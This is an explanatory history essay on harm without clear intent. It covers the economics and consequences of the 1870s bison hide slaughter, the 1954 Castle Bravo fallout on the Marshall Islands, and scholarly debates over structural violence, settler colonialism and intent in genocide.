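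Hunting bison paid very well. Taylor describes a crew of one shooter, two skinners and a cook that could take 60 hides a day. At $3 a hide, the crew would earn $4,500 in a month with 25 days of hunting, before the cost of ammunition and wagons. A cattle hand earned about $50 a month. Hunters had cleared most of Kansas by 1874, then moved south and wiped out the southern herd by 1879. The smaller northern herd lasted until about 1883, largely because the Sioux made hunting there extremely dangerous until the US Army defeated them.

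### Why the hunters did not stop sooner

Taylor argues that three conditions together explain the speed of the slaughter: the new tanning method, a world price for hides that barely fell as more reached the market, and open access, which meant that anyone could hunt and nobody limited the kill. A simplified version of Taylor's model shows how they worked together.

Suppose that a day's hunting costs a hunter $w$, including the wages he could have earned elsewhere, and that he gets a price $p$ for each hide. Bison are easier to find when there are more of them, so he kills $aS$ animals a day, where $S$ is the size of the herd and $a$ measures how efficient hunting is. His day brings in $paS$. While that is more than $w$, other people have a reason to take up hunting too, and with enough of them the herd shrinks. Newcomers stop arriving when a day's hunting only just covers its cost:

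$$paS = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{w}{pa}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A day's hunting costs $6, and a hunter facing a herd of 4 million kills 40 animals a day, so $a = 40/4{,}000{,}000 = 0.00001$.

| Situation | Value of one kill | Efficiency $a$ | Herd at which hunting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the meat sells | $0.20 | 0.00001 | 3,000,000 |
| Hides sell for leather | $3.00 | 0.00001 | 200,000 |
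| Hides sell, but the extra supply pushes the price down | $0.50 | 0.00001 | 1,200,000 |
| Hides sell at the full price and hunting becomes twice as efficient | $3.00 | 0.00002 | 100,000 |

In this example, before the tanning method, a hunter earns $8 a day from a herd of 4 million, only slightly more than his costs, so few people hunt. Afterwards, the same day's shooting earns $120, and many more people quickly take up hunting.

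The formula leaves out how fast bison breed and how much they are worth to the people who eat them. A hunter who spares a pregnant cow to protect next year's herd gains nothing, because someone else will probably shoot her. The Plains nations' loss was an externality. No hunter had to pay for it, just as the upstream firm in the textbook example does not pay for the fish its waste kills.

Taylor's full model accounts for differences in skill among hunters. As the herd shrinks, the least skilled hunters leave first, and the most skilled continue until the herd is too small to be worth hunting. If a herd of that size is too small to breed successfully, the species can die out. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Plains states.

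The world market matters (third row of the table) because, if the hides had sold only in the United States, the large supply would normally have lowered the price and discouraged hunters. But bison leather could replace cattle leather in many uses, and the world market for cattle hides was enormous. The United States supplied only about 0.5 percent of it in 1880, according to Taylor's 2007 draft. In the published price series, a hide was worth $3.93 in 1871 and $3.84 in 1875, when exports peaked.

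But that series comes from general hide and leather prices, so it could miss a fall in the price of bison hides alone. The Times article reported low prices in England and predicted a further drop, and some hunters sold hides for as little as 75 cents. This evidence weakens the claim that the price hardly moved, but not the explanation of the rush, because even at 75 cents a crew taking 60 hides a day earned several times what its members could have made in other jobs.

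### What the trade records show

American export statistics did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor estimated them by converting the value of all hide exports into a number of hides and subtracting those that probably came from cattle. The estimate assumes that only cattle hides were exported in 1870, before the new tanning method took hold, and in 1886, after the herds had gone. The remainder is about 6 million bison hides, 5 million from the southern herd and 1 million from the northern one. The number of animals killed was higher because hunters lost wounded bison and ruined many skins.

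Taylor's estimate involves many steps, so it needs checking against other evidence. The only railway that released figures carried about 459,000 hides from 1872 to 1874. Richard Dodge, an army colonel who wrote about the Plains, tripled this number to allow for two other railways and got nearly 1.4 million. Taylor's method gives 1.7 million exported hides for the same years. The estimated exports also fall almost to zero in 1880, between the end of the southern hunt and the start of the big northern one, although the calculation does not require this.

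The American share of raw hide imports into Britain and France rose by almost five percentage points during the southern slaughter of the 1870s, from a base of roughly half a percent. A general increase in European demand for leather would not explain this rise, because Europeans would have bought more hides from every country. In Canada, where tanners did not use the new method, the American share did not rise similarly. But Canada is a weak comparison because it already bought more than 90 percent of its raw hides from the United States, which left little room for an increase.

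The evidence for European demand is therefore good for the southern herd, but for the northern herd the rise in import share is too small to distinguish from chance. American tanneries had also begun to use bison hides by then. In January 1878 a trade journal reported that a large tannery in Cincinnati relied on them and that few hides still went to Europe.

### What happened to the bison nations

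By the early 1880s there were no herds left to hunt, and government rations were inadequate or never arrived. Some communities ate their horses and mules, spoiled food and old clothing. Some collected the bison bones that covered the plains and sold them for fertiliser.

To measure the damage, Feir and colleagues compared Native nations that had relied on bison as a primary food, and whose territory overlapped the area of the rapid slaughter, with Native nations that had never relied on bison. Both groups lived through colonisation, so the comparison is meant to separate the effects of losing the bison from those of the losses that nearly all Native Americans suffered.

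The height data come from the anthropologist Franz Boas, whose team measured thousands of Native Americans from around 1890 to 1903. Before the slaughter, adults from bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than those from other nations. Feir and colleagues examined how this gap changed among people born after 1886, when even stored pemmican would have run out. This difference-in-differences design removes any permanent difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally. It is valid only if heights in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

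| Outcome | Bison nations compared with other Native nations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A relative loss of 2.6 to 2.9 cm | People born after 1886 |
| Child survival | 15.5 percentage points fewer of their children survived | Mothers born after the slaughter began, 1900 census |
| Work | Men were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation | Men aged 20 to 65, 1900 census |
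| Income per person | About 25 percent lower | Reservations, 1945 to 2019 |

The bison nations lost their entire height advantage within a generation. The damage to children's growth may have been greater than the measurements show, because the smallest and weakest children were probably the most likely to die before anyone measured them. People born after the slaughter began were also more likely to be female than those in other nations. This is another sign of hunger, because male foetuses and newborns are more likely than female ones to die when their mothers are short of food.

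The census and income results are less secure than those for height, because there are no comparable figures from before the slaughter. Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gaps. Feir and colleagues tested many of these for income. The quality of farmland, the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, powers of self-government and the Dawes Act, which broke up reservations into individual plots, each made little difference to the estimate. But the income gap shrank by about a third, and became less statistically certain, when they allowed for the timing of railways and land seizures, the density of settlers and the forced merging of separate nations on one reservation. Some of the poverty may therefore come from these other parts of colonisation.

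The figure of 25 percent is also slightly too high. The estimate is a gap of 0.247 in the natural logarithm of income, which converts to about 22 percent:

$$1 - e^{-0.247} \approx 0.22$$

### Why the losses lasted

People who lose their livelihood can usually move away or learn another trade, but the US government made both difficult for Native Americans. They generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation, and the law did not clearly guarantee freedom of movement to all of them until 1940. Cattle ranching would have suited many former bison hunters, but government agents often resisted it and promoted crop farming instead.

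Starting again also takes money. A rancher has to buy cattle long before selling any, and a family moving to a city needs money to live on until it finds work. Feir and colleagues argue that a shortage of credit is one reason the bison nations never caught up. By 1930, men from these nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in farming, which the government helped finance, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction.

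In bison nations that had been closer to a bank in 1870, men were more likely to have moved into industry by 1930, and incomes were higher even between 1980 and 2019. Places where more banks failed during the Great Depression had worse outcomes later.

A nearby bank could also be a sign of good roads or plentiful jobs, rather than a cause of recovery. Feir and colleagues partly deal with this by allowing for distance to a city in some tests and for population density in 1870 in others. A larger gap in the evidence is that they measured the distance to banks, not the loans Native people received. Credit plausibly explains part of the recovery, but the study can't show how much.

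### Drought, horses and the robe trade

Some historians think the herds were already declining before the hide hunters arrived. *The Destruction of the Bison* (Isenberg 2000) emphasises the unstable grassland environment, the spread of hunting on horseback and the growth of the market for bison products. Dan Flores made a similar argument about the southern Plains in 1991. A wet period ended in the early 1850s, and several serious droughts followed. Horses made hunting easier and competed with bison for grass and winter shelter. Flores also suggested that cattle brought diseases, though the evidence for this is weak.

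Native hunters also killed bison for sale. By 1850, traders were shipping 200,000 to 300,000 robes a year down the Missouri River. Here too, most of the buyers were far away, in eastern towns, and used the robes as coats or carriage blankets.

A rough calculation shows how these pressures could have added up. In a standard model of population growth, the largest kill a herd can replace each year is a quarter of its natural growth rate multiplied by the number of animals the land can support. Taylor uses a growth rate of 20 percent and a capacity of 15 million:

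$$\frac{0.2 \times 15{,}000{,}000}{4} = 750{,}000$$

The naturalist William Hornaday, who wrote the classic history of the slaughter in 1889, thought people killed fewer than 500,000 bison a year before 1870, a number the herds could have replaced. But if drought halved the number of bison the Plains could support, the sustainable kill would have fallen to 375,000 a year, and hunting for robes and food might well have exceeded that.

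A slow decline before 1870 is therefore quite plausible. But drought and horses had been affecting the herds for decades, so they don't explain why the kill jumped to around a million a year in the early 1870s, just after the new tanning method appeared. Taylor argues that railways don't explain the timing either, because the Union Pacific had reached the middle of bison country in 1867, several years before the boom.

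Taylor's explanation, the demand for industrial leather, fits Canada less well. Bison disappeared there too, but Taylor's draft attributes much of the loss to the robe trade and to hunting by Native people and the Métis, who had both Indigenous and European ancestry. The herds could therefore collapse without demand for industrial leather. That demand better explains why the collapse in the United States was so fast, which left the Plains nations little time to find another way to live.

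### Whether anyone intended it

The hide hunters wanted money and the tanners wanted leather, but some American officials wanted the bison gone because of how the loss would affect Native people. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo". He thought the loss would make Native people depend on farming sooner, and he refused to keep hide hunters out of Sioux territory.

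Senior army officers held similar views. Smits (1994) searched military reports, private letters and the memoirs of soldiers and hunters for a link between army policy and the slaughter. According to Connect Savannah's summary of some of his findings, a military newspaper in 1869 reported General William Sherman's remark that the quickest way to make Plains peoples settle down was to send ten regiments to shoot the bison. In 1868, General Philip Sheridan wrote of making hostile warriors poor by destroying their "stock". Smits takes this to include bison, but it could refer only to horses.

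Nobody has found an order to exterminate the herds. Taylor points out that in the known cases, soldiers killed tens or hundreds of bison at a time, not hundreds of thousands. Feir and colleagues suggest that soldiers may have done more of the killing in the north, where hide exports were much lower, but a simpler explanation for the lower exports is that the northern herd was smaller.

The Army probably did more damage to the herds indirectly, by defeating the people who were keeping hunters away. Hide hunters went south of the Arkansas River into land that an 1867 treaty had reserved for the Comanche, and in June 1874 Comanche fighters attacked a group of them at Adobe Walls, in Texas. By 1875 the Army had crushed the resistance and opened the region to the hunters. The treaties had given Plains nations the right to exclude other hunters. The herds became what economists call an open-access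 resource because the government did not enforce that right and its soldiers defeated the people who tried to.

In June 1874 Congress tried to restrict the slaughter by passing a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land. President Ulysses Grant pocket-vetoed the bill by leaving it unsigned. The veto alone doesn't show his motive. Hunting limits would have been very hard to enforce across such a large and thinly populated area. Several states also passed laws, which had little effect.

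An export tax would have been easier to collect, because the hides bound for Europe passed through a few ports. In the invented example, a tax that cut the hunter's price from $3 to $1 would make hunting unprofitable once the herd fell to 600,000, rather than 200,000. The government could also limit hunting when it chose to. On the Pribilof Islands of Alaska, it allowed hunters to take no more than 100,000 fur seals a year.

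In the 1860s most observers expected the herds to shrink over decades, so few people could have predicted such a sudden collapse. But the Times article of August 1872 warned that hunting at the current rate would wipe out the herds within a few years. After that, European buyers could easily have learned the effect of their orders, so their part in the harm was at best foreseeable but ignored. The hunters could see the herds disappearing, so they foresaw the destruction and accepted it.

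Delano wanted Plains nations to give up hunting and take up farming, and he saw the loss of their food supply as a way to bring that about. Whatever one concludes in the wider debate about intent in colonisation, he intended this harm by the test used for the siege, because his plan relied on it. The hunters would have come for the money whether or not he approved, but he had the authority to try to keep them off Sioux land and chose not to use it.

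## Nuclear fallout on the Marshall Islands in 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, its most powerful nuclear explosion, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Within hours, radioactive dust was falling on people who lived more than 150 kilometres away. The US government planned the test and recorded its decisions almost hour by hour, which makes it possible to separate its scientists' mistakes from its officials' choices.

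*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) gives a detailed account of those decisions. One author worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other at the US Defense Department. They reject several accusations against the task force that ran the test, so their criticisms of it carry some weight.

### Why the tests took place there

In early 1946 the US Navy needed a site to test atomic bombs against ships, with a sheltered anchorage, mild weather, a bomber base within 1,000 miles and as few inhabitants as possible. Bikini had 162 people, who owned the land. Their leaders agreed to leave, but Marshallese custom gave them no way to refuse such a request. The Navy moved them to Rongerik, an atoll too poor to feed them, and by early 1948 they were starving. They ended up on Kili, a small island without a lagoon. In December 1947 the United States also moved the 145 people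 of Enewetak to Ujelang, which had less than a sixth as much land.

From 1947 the United States governed the islands for the United Nations, under an agreement that allowed military bases. From 1951 it tested smaller bombs in Nevada but kept the largest for the Pacific. An accident at a remote site can hurt fewer people, which is a serious argument for choosing one. But the people near this site had no vote in the United States and could not force it to test elsewhere.

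### What the planners expected

Before the first very large test, at Enewetak in 1952, the task force put the people of Ujelang on a ship for three days as a precaution. Afterwards, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that a huge explosion carries most of its debris into the stratosphere, where it stays until much of the radioactivity has decayed. Partly for this reason and partly to save money, planners decided to avoid evacuating islanders for the 1954 tests if they could.

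They did add safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of dangerous fallout instead of six, for example, and for a wider path downwind. They assumed that debris from the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet there, would fall at the usual 5,000 feet an hour:

$$\frac{60{,}000}{5{,}000} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

The planners thought the fallout would be too weak and too scattered to hurt anyone by the time it came down. But Bravo threw up coarse grains of coral, which fell much faster. The planners had also treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide, while the real cloud spread to about 100 miles, which Kunkle and Ristvet consider the main reason the forecast failed. The planners had at least a hint that their theory was wrong, because the scientist Harold Plank had reported in July 1953 that some fallout in 1952 might have come from the upper cloud.

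The explosion was also about two and a half times as powerful as expected, 15 megatons instead of 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Eleven days earlier, the designers had sent the task force's scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons to use in safety planning. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a blast of the expected size would have contaminated Rongelap anyway. Their figures for the whole 1954 series suggest that power alone does not reliably predict fallout. The doses below, in roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), are what someone would have received by living on Rongelap throughout the series.

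| Test at Bikini | Power (megatons) | Where the bomb was | Dose at Rongelap (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | Reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | Barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | Island | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | Barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | Barge | 1.7 |

Yankee was nearly as powerful as Bravo but delivered about a hundredth of the dose. The winds differed between tests, so the table can't show how much the barges reduced the dose. But the task force had developed them partly to reduce local fallout, because a bomb over deep water lifts less solid material. The task force put Bravo on the reef because the scientists wanted detailed measurements that required solid ground.

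### The wind

At midnight before the test, forecasters told the commanders that the lower winds were light and variable. On the most pessimistic assumption, these winds would blow towards Rongelap. The commanders discussed the atoll by name, decided that fallout would take too long to get there, and did not evacuate the islanders. *The Bravo Accident* adds that they downgraded the weather outlook to "unfavorable" and ordered their own ships 50 miles further out to sea.

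Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later blamed an unexpected shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet disagree, arguing that the important upper winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, a normal error, and that the lower winds carried little of the fallout that reached Rongelap. If they are right, Strauss was wrong, and so are those who accuse the commanders of knowing that the wind would carry dangerous fallout to the atoll. The winds had been somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the bomb was ready, but the commanders had orders not to fire before 1 March.

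### How long people waited

The bomb went off at 6.45 a.m. By about 10 a.m. a fine powder was settling on Rongelap, where it whitened people's hair and stuck to their skin. Officials had given the islanders no instructions about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative.

That afternoon an automatic recorder at an American weather station on Rongerik went off the top of its scale. The commanders doubted the reading because a survey aircraft had reported clean air in the area, but the aircraft had not flown near Rongerik. In the evening they ordered two more surveys, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by 9 p.m. the commanders knew enough to work out that both atolls would need evacuating.

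Just after midnight, officers told the Americans on Rongerik to shelter in metal buildings. Radiation monitors landed on Rongelap late the next afternoon and gave similar advice. A destroyer could not reach the island until the following morning, partly because the Navy's Pacific command had declined to set aside any transport for emergency evacuations.

| Atoll | People | Hours from explosion to last departure | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
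|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 Americans | 34 | 78 |
| Rongelap | 64 | 53 | 130 |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 59 | 80 |
| Utrik | 154 | 78 | 17 |
| Ailuk | About 400 | Not evacuated | 13 over a lifetime |

The task force's normal limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens. The estimates leave out radiation from anything people swallowed. Most of the dose comes early because fallout weakens quickly. Someone who stayed on Rongelap permanently would have received roughly 180 roentgens from Bravo, so the evacuation prevented little more than a quarter of the exposure.

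The commanders expected people on Ailuk to receive a lifetime dose of just under 20 roentgens, about five times the staff limit. They decided this was acceptable because it was below a special limit for aircrews who flew through the radioactive clouds. But those men were trained volunteers who were not eating and drinking on a contaminated island. Two more ships were available, and evacuating the islanders on 4 March would have cut their exposure by about two-thirds. Evacuation had its own dangers, since the surf at Utrik nearly overturned two rafts full of people. Still, the commanders now had measurements instead of a mistaken forecast, and they accepted an exposure they foresaw.

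### Burns, thyroid disease and cancer

When the people from Rongelap reached the US base at Kwajalein, 18 of the 64 had itching or burning skin and eyes, and some felt sick. Over the next few weeks many developed skin burns, especially on the tops of their feet, and some lost hair. Their blood cell counts fell and began to recover in early April. Doctors found no acute radiation illness among the people from Utrik.

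The most distinctive later harm was to the thyroid, a gland in the neck that absorbs iodine. Fallout contains radioactive iodine, and a child's thyroid receives a higher dose from the same amount because it is smaller. Doctors found the first thyroid nodules among the Rongelap children in 1963. Most of those who were under ten at the time of the test eventually developed nodules.

In *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007) report a nationwide survey conducted between 1993 and 1997. They examined 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60 percent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. These can't all be attributed to fallout, because some thyroid cancers would have occurred anyway, and careful screening finds slow-growing ones that patients might never have noticed. The survey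 may also have missed cases caused by fallout, because it could not examine anyone who had died in the previous four decades.

In 2010 the US National Cancer Institute estimated the total effect. It projected that fallout might account for up to 1.6 percent of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. Among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, fallout would account for 55 percent of cancers. That would more than double the number they could otherwise expect:

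$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.55} \approx 2.2$$

The institute calculated these figures rather than counting patients. It reconstructed the doses from old measurements and applied risk estimates based largely on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Those survivors were exposed mainly to a brief burst of radiation from outside the body, whereas many Marshallese also consumed contaminated food and water, and few records show how much. The result depends heavily on such assumptions. The institute's preliminary estimate in 2004 was about three times as many extra cancers. The projection leaves out burns, non-cancerous thyroid disease and the effects of losing one's home. The national figure of 1.6 percent is low partly because it averages the northern atolls with southern ones that received much less fallout.

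### Project 4.1 and the claim of a deliberate experiment

On 11 March a medical team took over the care of the evacuees under a programme called Project 4.1. Its doctors treated them but also studied them, seeing a rare chance to learn what fallout does to people. Under the project's directive, staff were to discuss it only with those who had a "need to know", according to the National Security Archive. Researchers published 54 papers on the exposed people's health in the first 15 years.

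Many Marshallese came to suspect that the government had exposed them on purpose. Hughes's *Remembering Castle Bravo* argues that recently declassified documents cast doubt on the claim that the exposure was an accident. Part of the dispute is over a list of research projects, which includes Project 4.1 and is dated November 1953, months before the test. Officials reply that someone added the project to the list after the test. If the entry was made in 1953, it would be strong evidence that the exposure was planned.

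Most of the other evidence suggests an accident. The fallout also hit 28 American servicemen. The recorder on Rongerik was a poor instrument for an experiment on heavily exposed people, because it could measure no more than 0.1 roentgens an hour. Monitors found 14 times that level on Rongelap a day and a half after the explosion. The research team also missed the first ten days. In 1995 an advisory committee appointed by President Clinton found no evidence that the exposure was deliberate. The test did not require anyone to be exposed to the fallout, so by the standard used for the siege, the harm was unintended.

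Research interests could more plausibly have influenced what happened to the islanders afterwards. The doctors advised that the people from Rongelap should receive no further radiation for at least 12 years. Officials postponed their return in 1955 because the atoll was still unsafe, but sent them home in June 1957, three years after the fallout. Radiation on the island was then about 0.5 roentgens a year, eight times the normal level, not counting contaminated food. This was small compared with what the islanders had already received, but the doctors had advised against any more. Researchers wrote that people living there would allow "a most valuable ecological radiation study on human beings". This shows that scientists saw a benefit in the islanders being there, though it doesn't prove that officials sent them back for research. Kunkle and Ristvet themselves think it debatable whether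 the islanders should have returned so soon.

In May 1985 the people of Rongelap left again because they no longer trusted American assurances that the atoll was safe. The environmental group Greenpeace carried about 300 of them to Mejatto, an island in Kwajalein Atoll.

### An accident with a chosen location

Bravo was an accident in the sense that the scientists did not expect so large a blast or such rapid fallout from the upper cloud. But officials had decided years earlier that Marshall Islanders would be exposed to the risk of such surprises. Similarly, a government that stores explosives beside a village with no power to object has chosen who will be in danger if they blow up by chance.

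The planners knew that their forecasts were uncertain, which is why they added safety margins, so they could have foreseen the danger of leaving people in place without instructions or a ship on call, but they ignored it. Their best defence is that the 1952 test had produced little fallout nearby and that moving people can also do great harm, as the starvation on Rongerik showed. But a temporary evacuation need not have been like the removal from Bikini. The people of Ujelang had spent only three days at sea in 1952, and in 1954 a single destroyer carried most of the people on Rongelap and Ailinginae. After Bravo the danger was known, yet the task force carried out five more tests by mid-May, all of which left measurable fallout on inhabited islands, and American testing in the Marshall Islands continued until 1958.

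### Compensation

On 20 April 1954, Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to require better precautions and compensation. The United States replied that the suggestions were "eminently reasonable" but that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health.

Fallout from Bravo also hit a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, one of whom died in September 1954. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 for losses from Bravo and other tests, but the National Security Archive reports that Marshallese victims of Bravo received nothing until the mid-1960s. Japan's government could press its citizens' claims as a U.S. ally, while the Marshallese were governed by the United States, the country they were claiming against.

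A 1986 agreement provided a $150 million fund, which the United States regards as a full and final settlement. A claims tribunal set up under the agreement awarded more than $2 billion but could pay only a small part of it, and closed in 2010. In 2023 a separate American plan to compensate people harmed by nuclear programmes excluded the Marshall Islands, according to PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023). A renewed agreement with the United States, approved in 2024, includes $700 million for a trust fund that can partly help the affected atolls.

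In October 2026 the UN human rights office called for reparations, an acknowledgement from the UN body that had allowed the tests to continue, and the release of classified records, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The records might help settle when Project 4.1 was planned.

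## How scholars explain the pattern, and where it fails

In the cases of fallout on Rongelap, smallpox in Mexico and the hide trade on the Great Plains, most of the people who caused the harm were not trying to hurt those who suffered it. Scholars disagree about why such harm has happened so often and how far the lack of intent excuses anyone. The table compares the five historical cases.

| Case | Route | What the stronger party knew | What made people vulnerable | Who could have reduced the harm |
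|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas after 1492 | Infection, made worse by forced labour, hunger and war | Nothing about germs, but settlers on Hispaniola heard in 1511 that they were working people to death | No childhood exposure to the diseases; loss of food and nursing | The Spanish Crown and the settlers, by ending forced labour |
| Western Samoa, 1918 | Influenza on a passenger ship | Newspapers and radio had reported the danger | Long isolation; too few healthy people to nurse the sick | Officials in Auckland and Apia |
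| New Zealand, about 1818 to 1840 | Muskets sold into existing rivalries | Regular traders knew about the killing by the early 1820s | Unequal access to guns | Traders, the authorities in Sydney and the Māori leaders who went to war |
| The Great Plains, 1871 to 1883 | Demand for hides, which destroyed a food supply | Hunters saw the herds disappearing, and some officials welcomed it | Reliance on bison; treaty rights that the government did not enforce | Congress, the president and the Army |
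| The Marshall Islands, 1954 | Radioactive dust carried by the wind | Forecasts were uncertain before the test; measurements were clear afterwards | No vote, no instructions and no ship on call | The task force and the officials who chose the site |

Infection was the main route of harm in only two of the five cases, so a theory about disease can't explain the whole pattern. In every case, people on the stronger side could have reduced the harm, even when they couldn't have prevented the first infections.

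### Geography and germs

Environmental explanations start from conditions that nobody chose. Diamond's argument about the shape of the continents is the best-known example. It would explain why contact had such similar results under Spanish, English and French colonisers despite their different aims. The Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion* accordingly describes the deaths in the Americas as "unforeseen outcomes".

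Some epidemics fit this account closely. American Indian magazine's *The Plague Apocalypse Is Us* retells a report by William Bradford, a leader of Plymouth colony, about an outbreak in the 1630s among an isolated group on the upper Connecticut River. A few Europeans tried to help, but Bradford estimated that 950 of the 1,000 people died. Colonial rule can hardly explain these deaths, since the colonists did not yet rule the group. But even here the virus was only part of the cause. Bradford wrote that the sick could not make a fire or fetch water for one another.

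The main objection is that the same germs had very different effects depending on what people did. In *Disease Has Never Been Just Disease for Native Americans*, Ostler (2020) points out that smallpox did not reach the Ohio Valley and the Great Lakes until 1756 and 1757, a century or more after first contact. Native men whom the French had recruited to fight the British caught it in the east and carried it home. Jones cites Stephen Kunitz, who found that Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans and attributes this to differences in how Europeans seized land.

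Geography explains well why one side had the ships and the diseases, and why people on remote islands had little immunity. It doesn't explain why one Samoan port imposed a quarantine in 1918 and the other did not. It also explains little about the harm caused by the hide trade or by hydrogen bombs.

### Unequal exposure

Structural explanations start from institutions and inequality. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence as anything that keeps people's lives avoidably worse than they could be. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, he argued, but a death from it today, when doctors know how to treat it, counts as violence even if nobody attacked the patient. Galtung called this structural violence because it comes from how a society distributes power and resources and may have no identifiable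 culprit.

Paul Farmer, an American doctor and anthropologist who treated patients in rural Haiti, applied the idea to disease. In *On Suffering and Structural Violence* (1996), he described a young woman named Acéphie, whose family had farmed a fertile valley until a hydroelectric dam flooded it. The family moved to the hills, where poverty led her into a relationship with a soldier, one of the few local men with a salary. She later died of AIDS. By flooding the farm, the dam had indirectly left her with fewer ways to avoid HIV.

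Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) uses "slow violence" for damage that spreads gradually and out of sight, so that people often don't regard it as violence. The Marshall Islands are one of his examples. By the time thyroid disease appeared among the Rongelap children, the nuclear test was no longer in the news.

Archaeologists have applied the same ideas to early colonial America. *Devastation beyond germs* (Decker 2017) reviews two such studies from the collection *Beyond Germs*. Clark Larsen treats Spanish Florida as a clear case of structural violence, in which institutions and policies kept Native people from reaching their full potential. Debra Martin goes further. She describes "creeping genocide" in the Southwest and argues that colonial practices did more damage there than epidemics.

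This approach covers all five cases, but its breadth is also its main weakness. If every avoidable inequality is violence, the word applies equally to a massacre and to an underfunded clinic. Historians can find some inequality before any disaster, which makes the theory hard to test. It can also understate the role of individuals. Both Samoan territories had military governors whom Samoans could not vote out, yet Poyer kept influenza out and Logan did not.

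A defender of structural explanations could fairly reply that a better system would not have made so many lives depend on which officer happened to be in charge. This suggests that structural explanations are better at explaining why the same groups keep ending up exposed than why a disaster happens in one place and not in another.

### Societies that want land

Scholars of settler colonialism offer a more specific explanation. They distinguish colonies that exploit Indigenous people's labour from colonies whose settlers want the land for themselves (Schayegh, 2024, *Settler colonial studies*). Employers of forced labour need living workers, but for settlers who want farms, the people already living there are an obstacle. The settlers may kill them, move them or absorb them into the new society, but each method removes them as a separate people with a claim to the land.

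The best-known version comes from the Australian scholar Patrick Wolfe. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he calls this a "logic of elimination" and argues that it has sometimes led to genocide but is not the same as genocide. The Australian historian Tony Barta went further and wrote of "relations of genocide". He argued that present-day Australians, whatever they intend, have such a relation to Aboriginal people because they live on land that earlier settlers took by force.

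Australia's early history shows why this argument is attractive. Moses (2000), in *An antipodean genocide?*, notes that the first governor, Arthur Phillip, arrived in 1788 with instructions to "live in kindness" with the inhabitants. The British at first imagined small farms, with room for everyone. In 1822 Britain cut the duty on Australian wool to one-sixth of the duty on German wool, and sheep farming became far more profitable. Settlers moved inland and took the land and water that Aboriginal people needed for food. Moses concludes that most deaths were unintended side effects of colonisation, but inevitable once Europeans had decided to occupy the country and build an economy on grazing.

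Schayegh reports that critics think the theory gives too little weight to particular events and to what Indigenous people did, and that it tends to present what settlers wanted as what actually happened. Its leading scholars also generally count a place as a settler colony only if settlers became a majority and gained independence. That definition leaves out most places where settlers failed, so it makes elimination look more inevitable than it was.

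The theory also fits only some of the five cases. It works well for the Plains, where the loss of the bison helped open land to settlers. But the Spanish on Hispaniola mainly wanted workers, and the worst of the musket fighting came before Britain governed New Zealand. The United States took land in the Marshall Islands for a test site, not for settlement.

Moses agrees with critics that Barta avoids the question of who made the decisions. He instead treats intent as something that can develop. Colonists arrived without any plan to exterminate people. When Aboriginal resistance threatened the grazing economy, settlers demanded protection, and some governments became willing to consider extermination. This explanation is more convincing than either a genocidal plan from the beginning or a process without decision-makers, because it can account for both Phillip's instructions and the later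 massacres.

### Whether genocide requires intent

The United Nations adopted a legal definition of genocide in 1948. Under Article II of the Genocide Convention, the crime requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". It also requires at least one of five acts, which Australian Museum's *Surviving genocide* lists:

- killing members of the group
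- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births
- forcibly transferring children to another group

The political scientist Guenter Lewy uses this definition in History News Network's *Were American Indians the Victims of Genocide?* to argue that the deaths from epidemics can't be genocide, however many there were, because Europeans brought the diseases by accident. Moses similarly thinks genocide should correspond to murder, which requires an intention that manslaughter does not.

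The historian David Stannard rejects this separation. He compares Native people who died of introduced diseases with Jews who died of hunger and illness in Nazi ghettos, whom historians count among the victims of the Holocaust. Stannard called the crowded missions of California "furnaces of death", but Lewy replies that the missionaries did not want their converts to die, whereas the Nazis deliberately withheld food and medicine. Lewy is right that this difference matters, because the legal definition excludes unintended harm. But the definition does include a great deal of indirect harm. The ghettos show that disease can be a method of genocide, and the third act on the list covers such methods.

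Some lawyers would lower the requirement for intent, so that a person who commits one of the five acts knowing that it will help destroy a group would be guilty even without wanting that result. The definition would then cover some harm that people foresaw and accepted. The change would also address a difficulty that Prindle Institute's *The Question of Genocide in Australian History* identifies in colonial cases, where a government may not aim to destroy a people but fails to stop the activities that destroy them. Most interpreters of the Convention still require the specific purpose.

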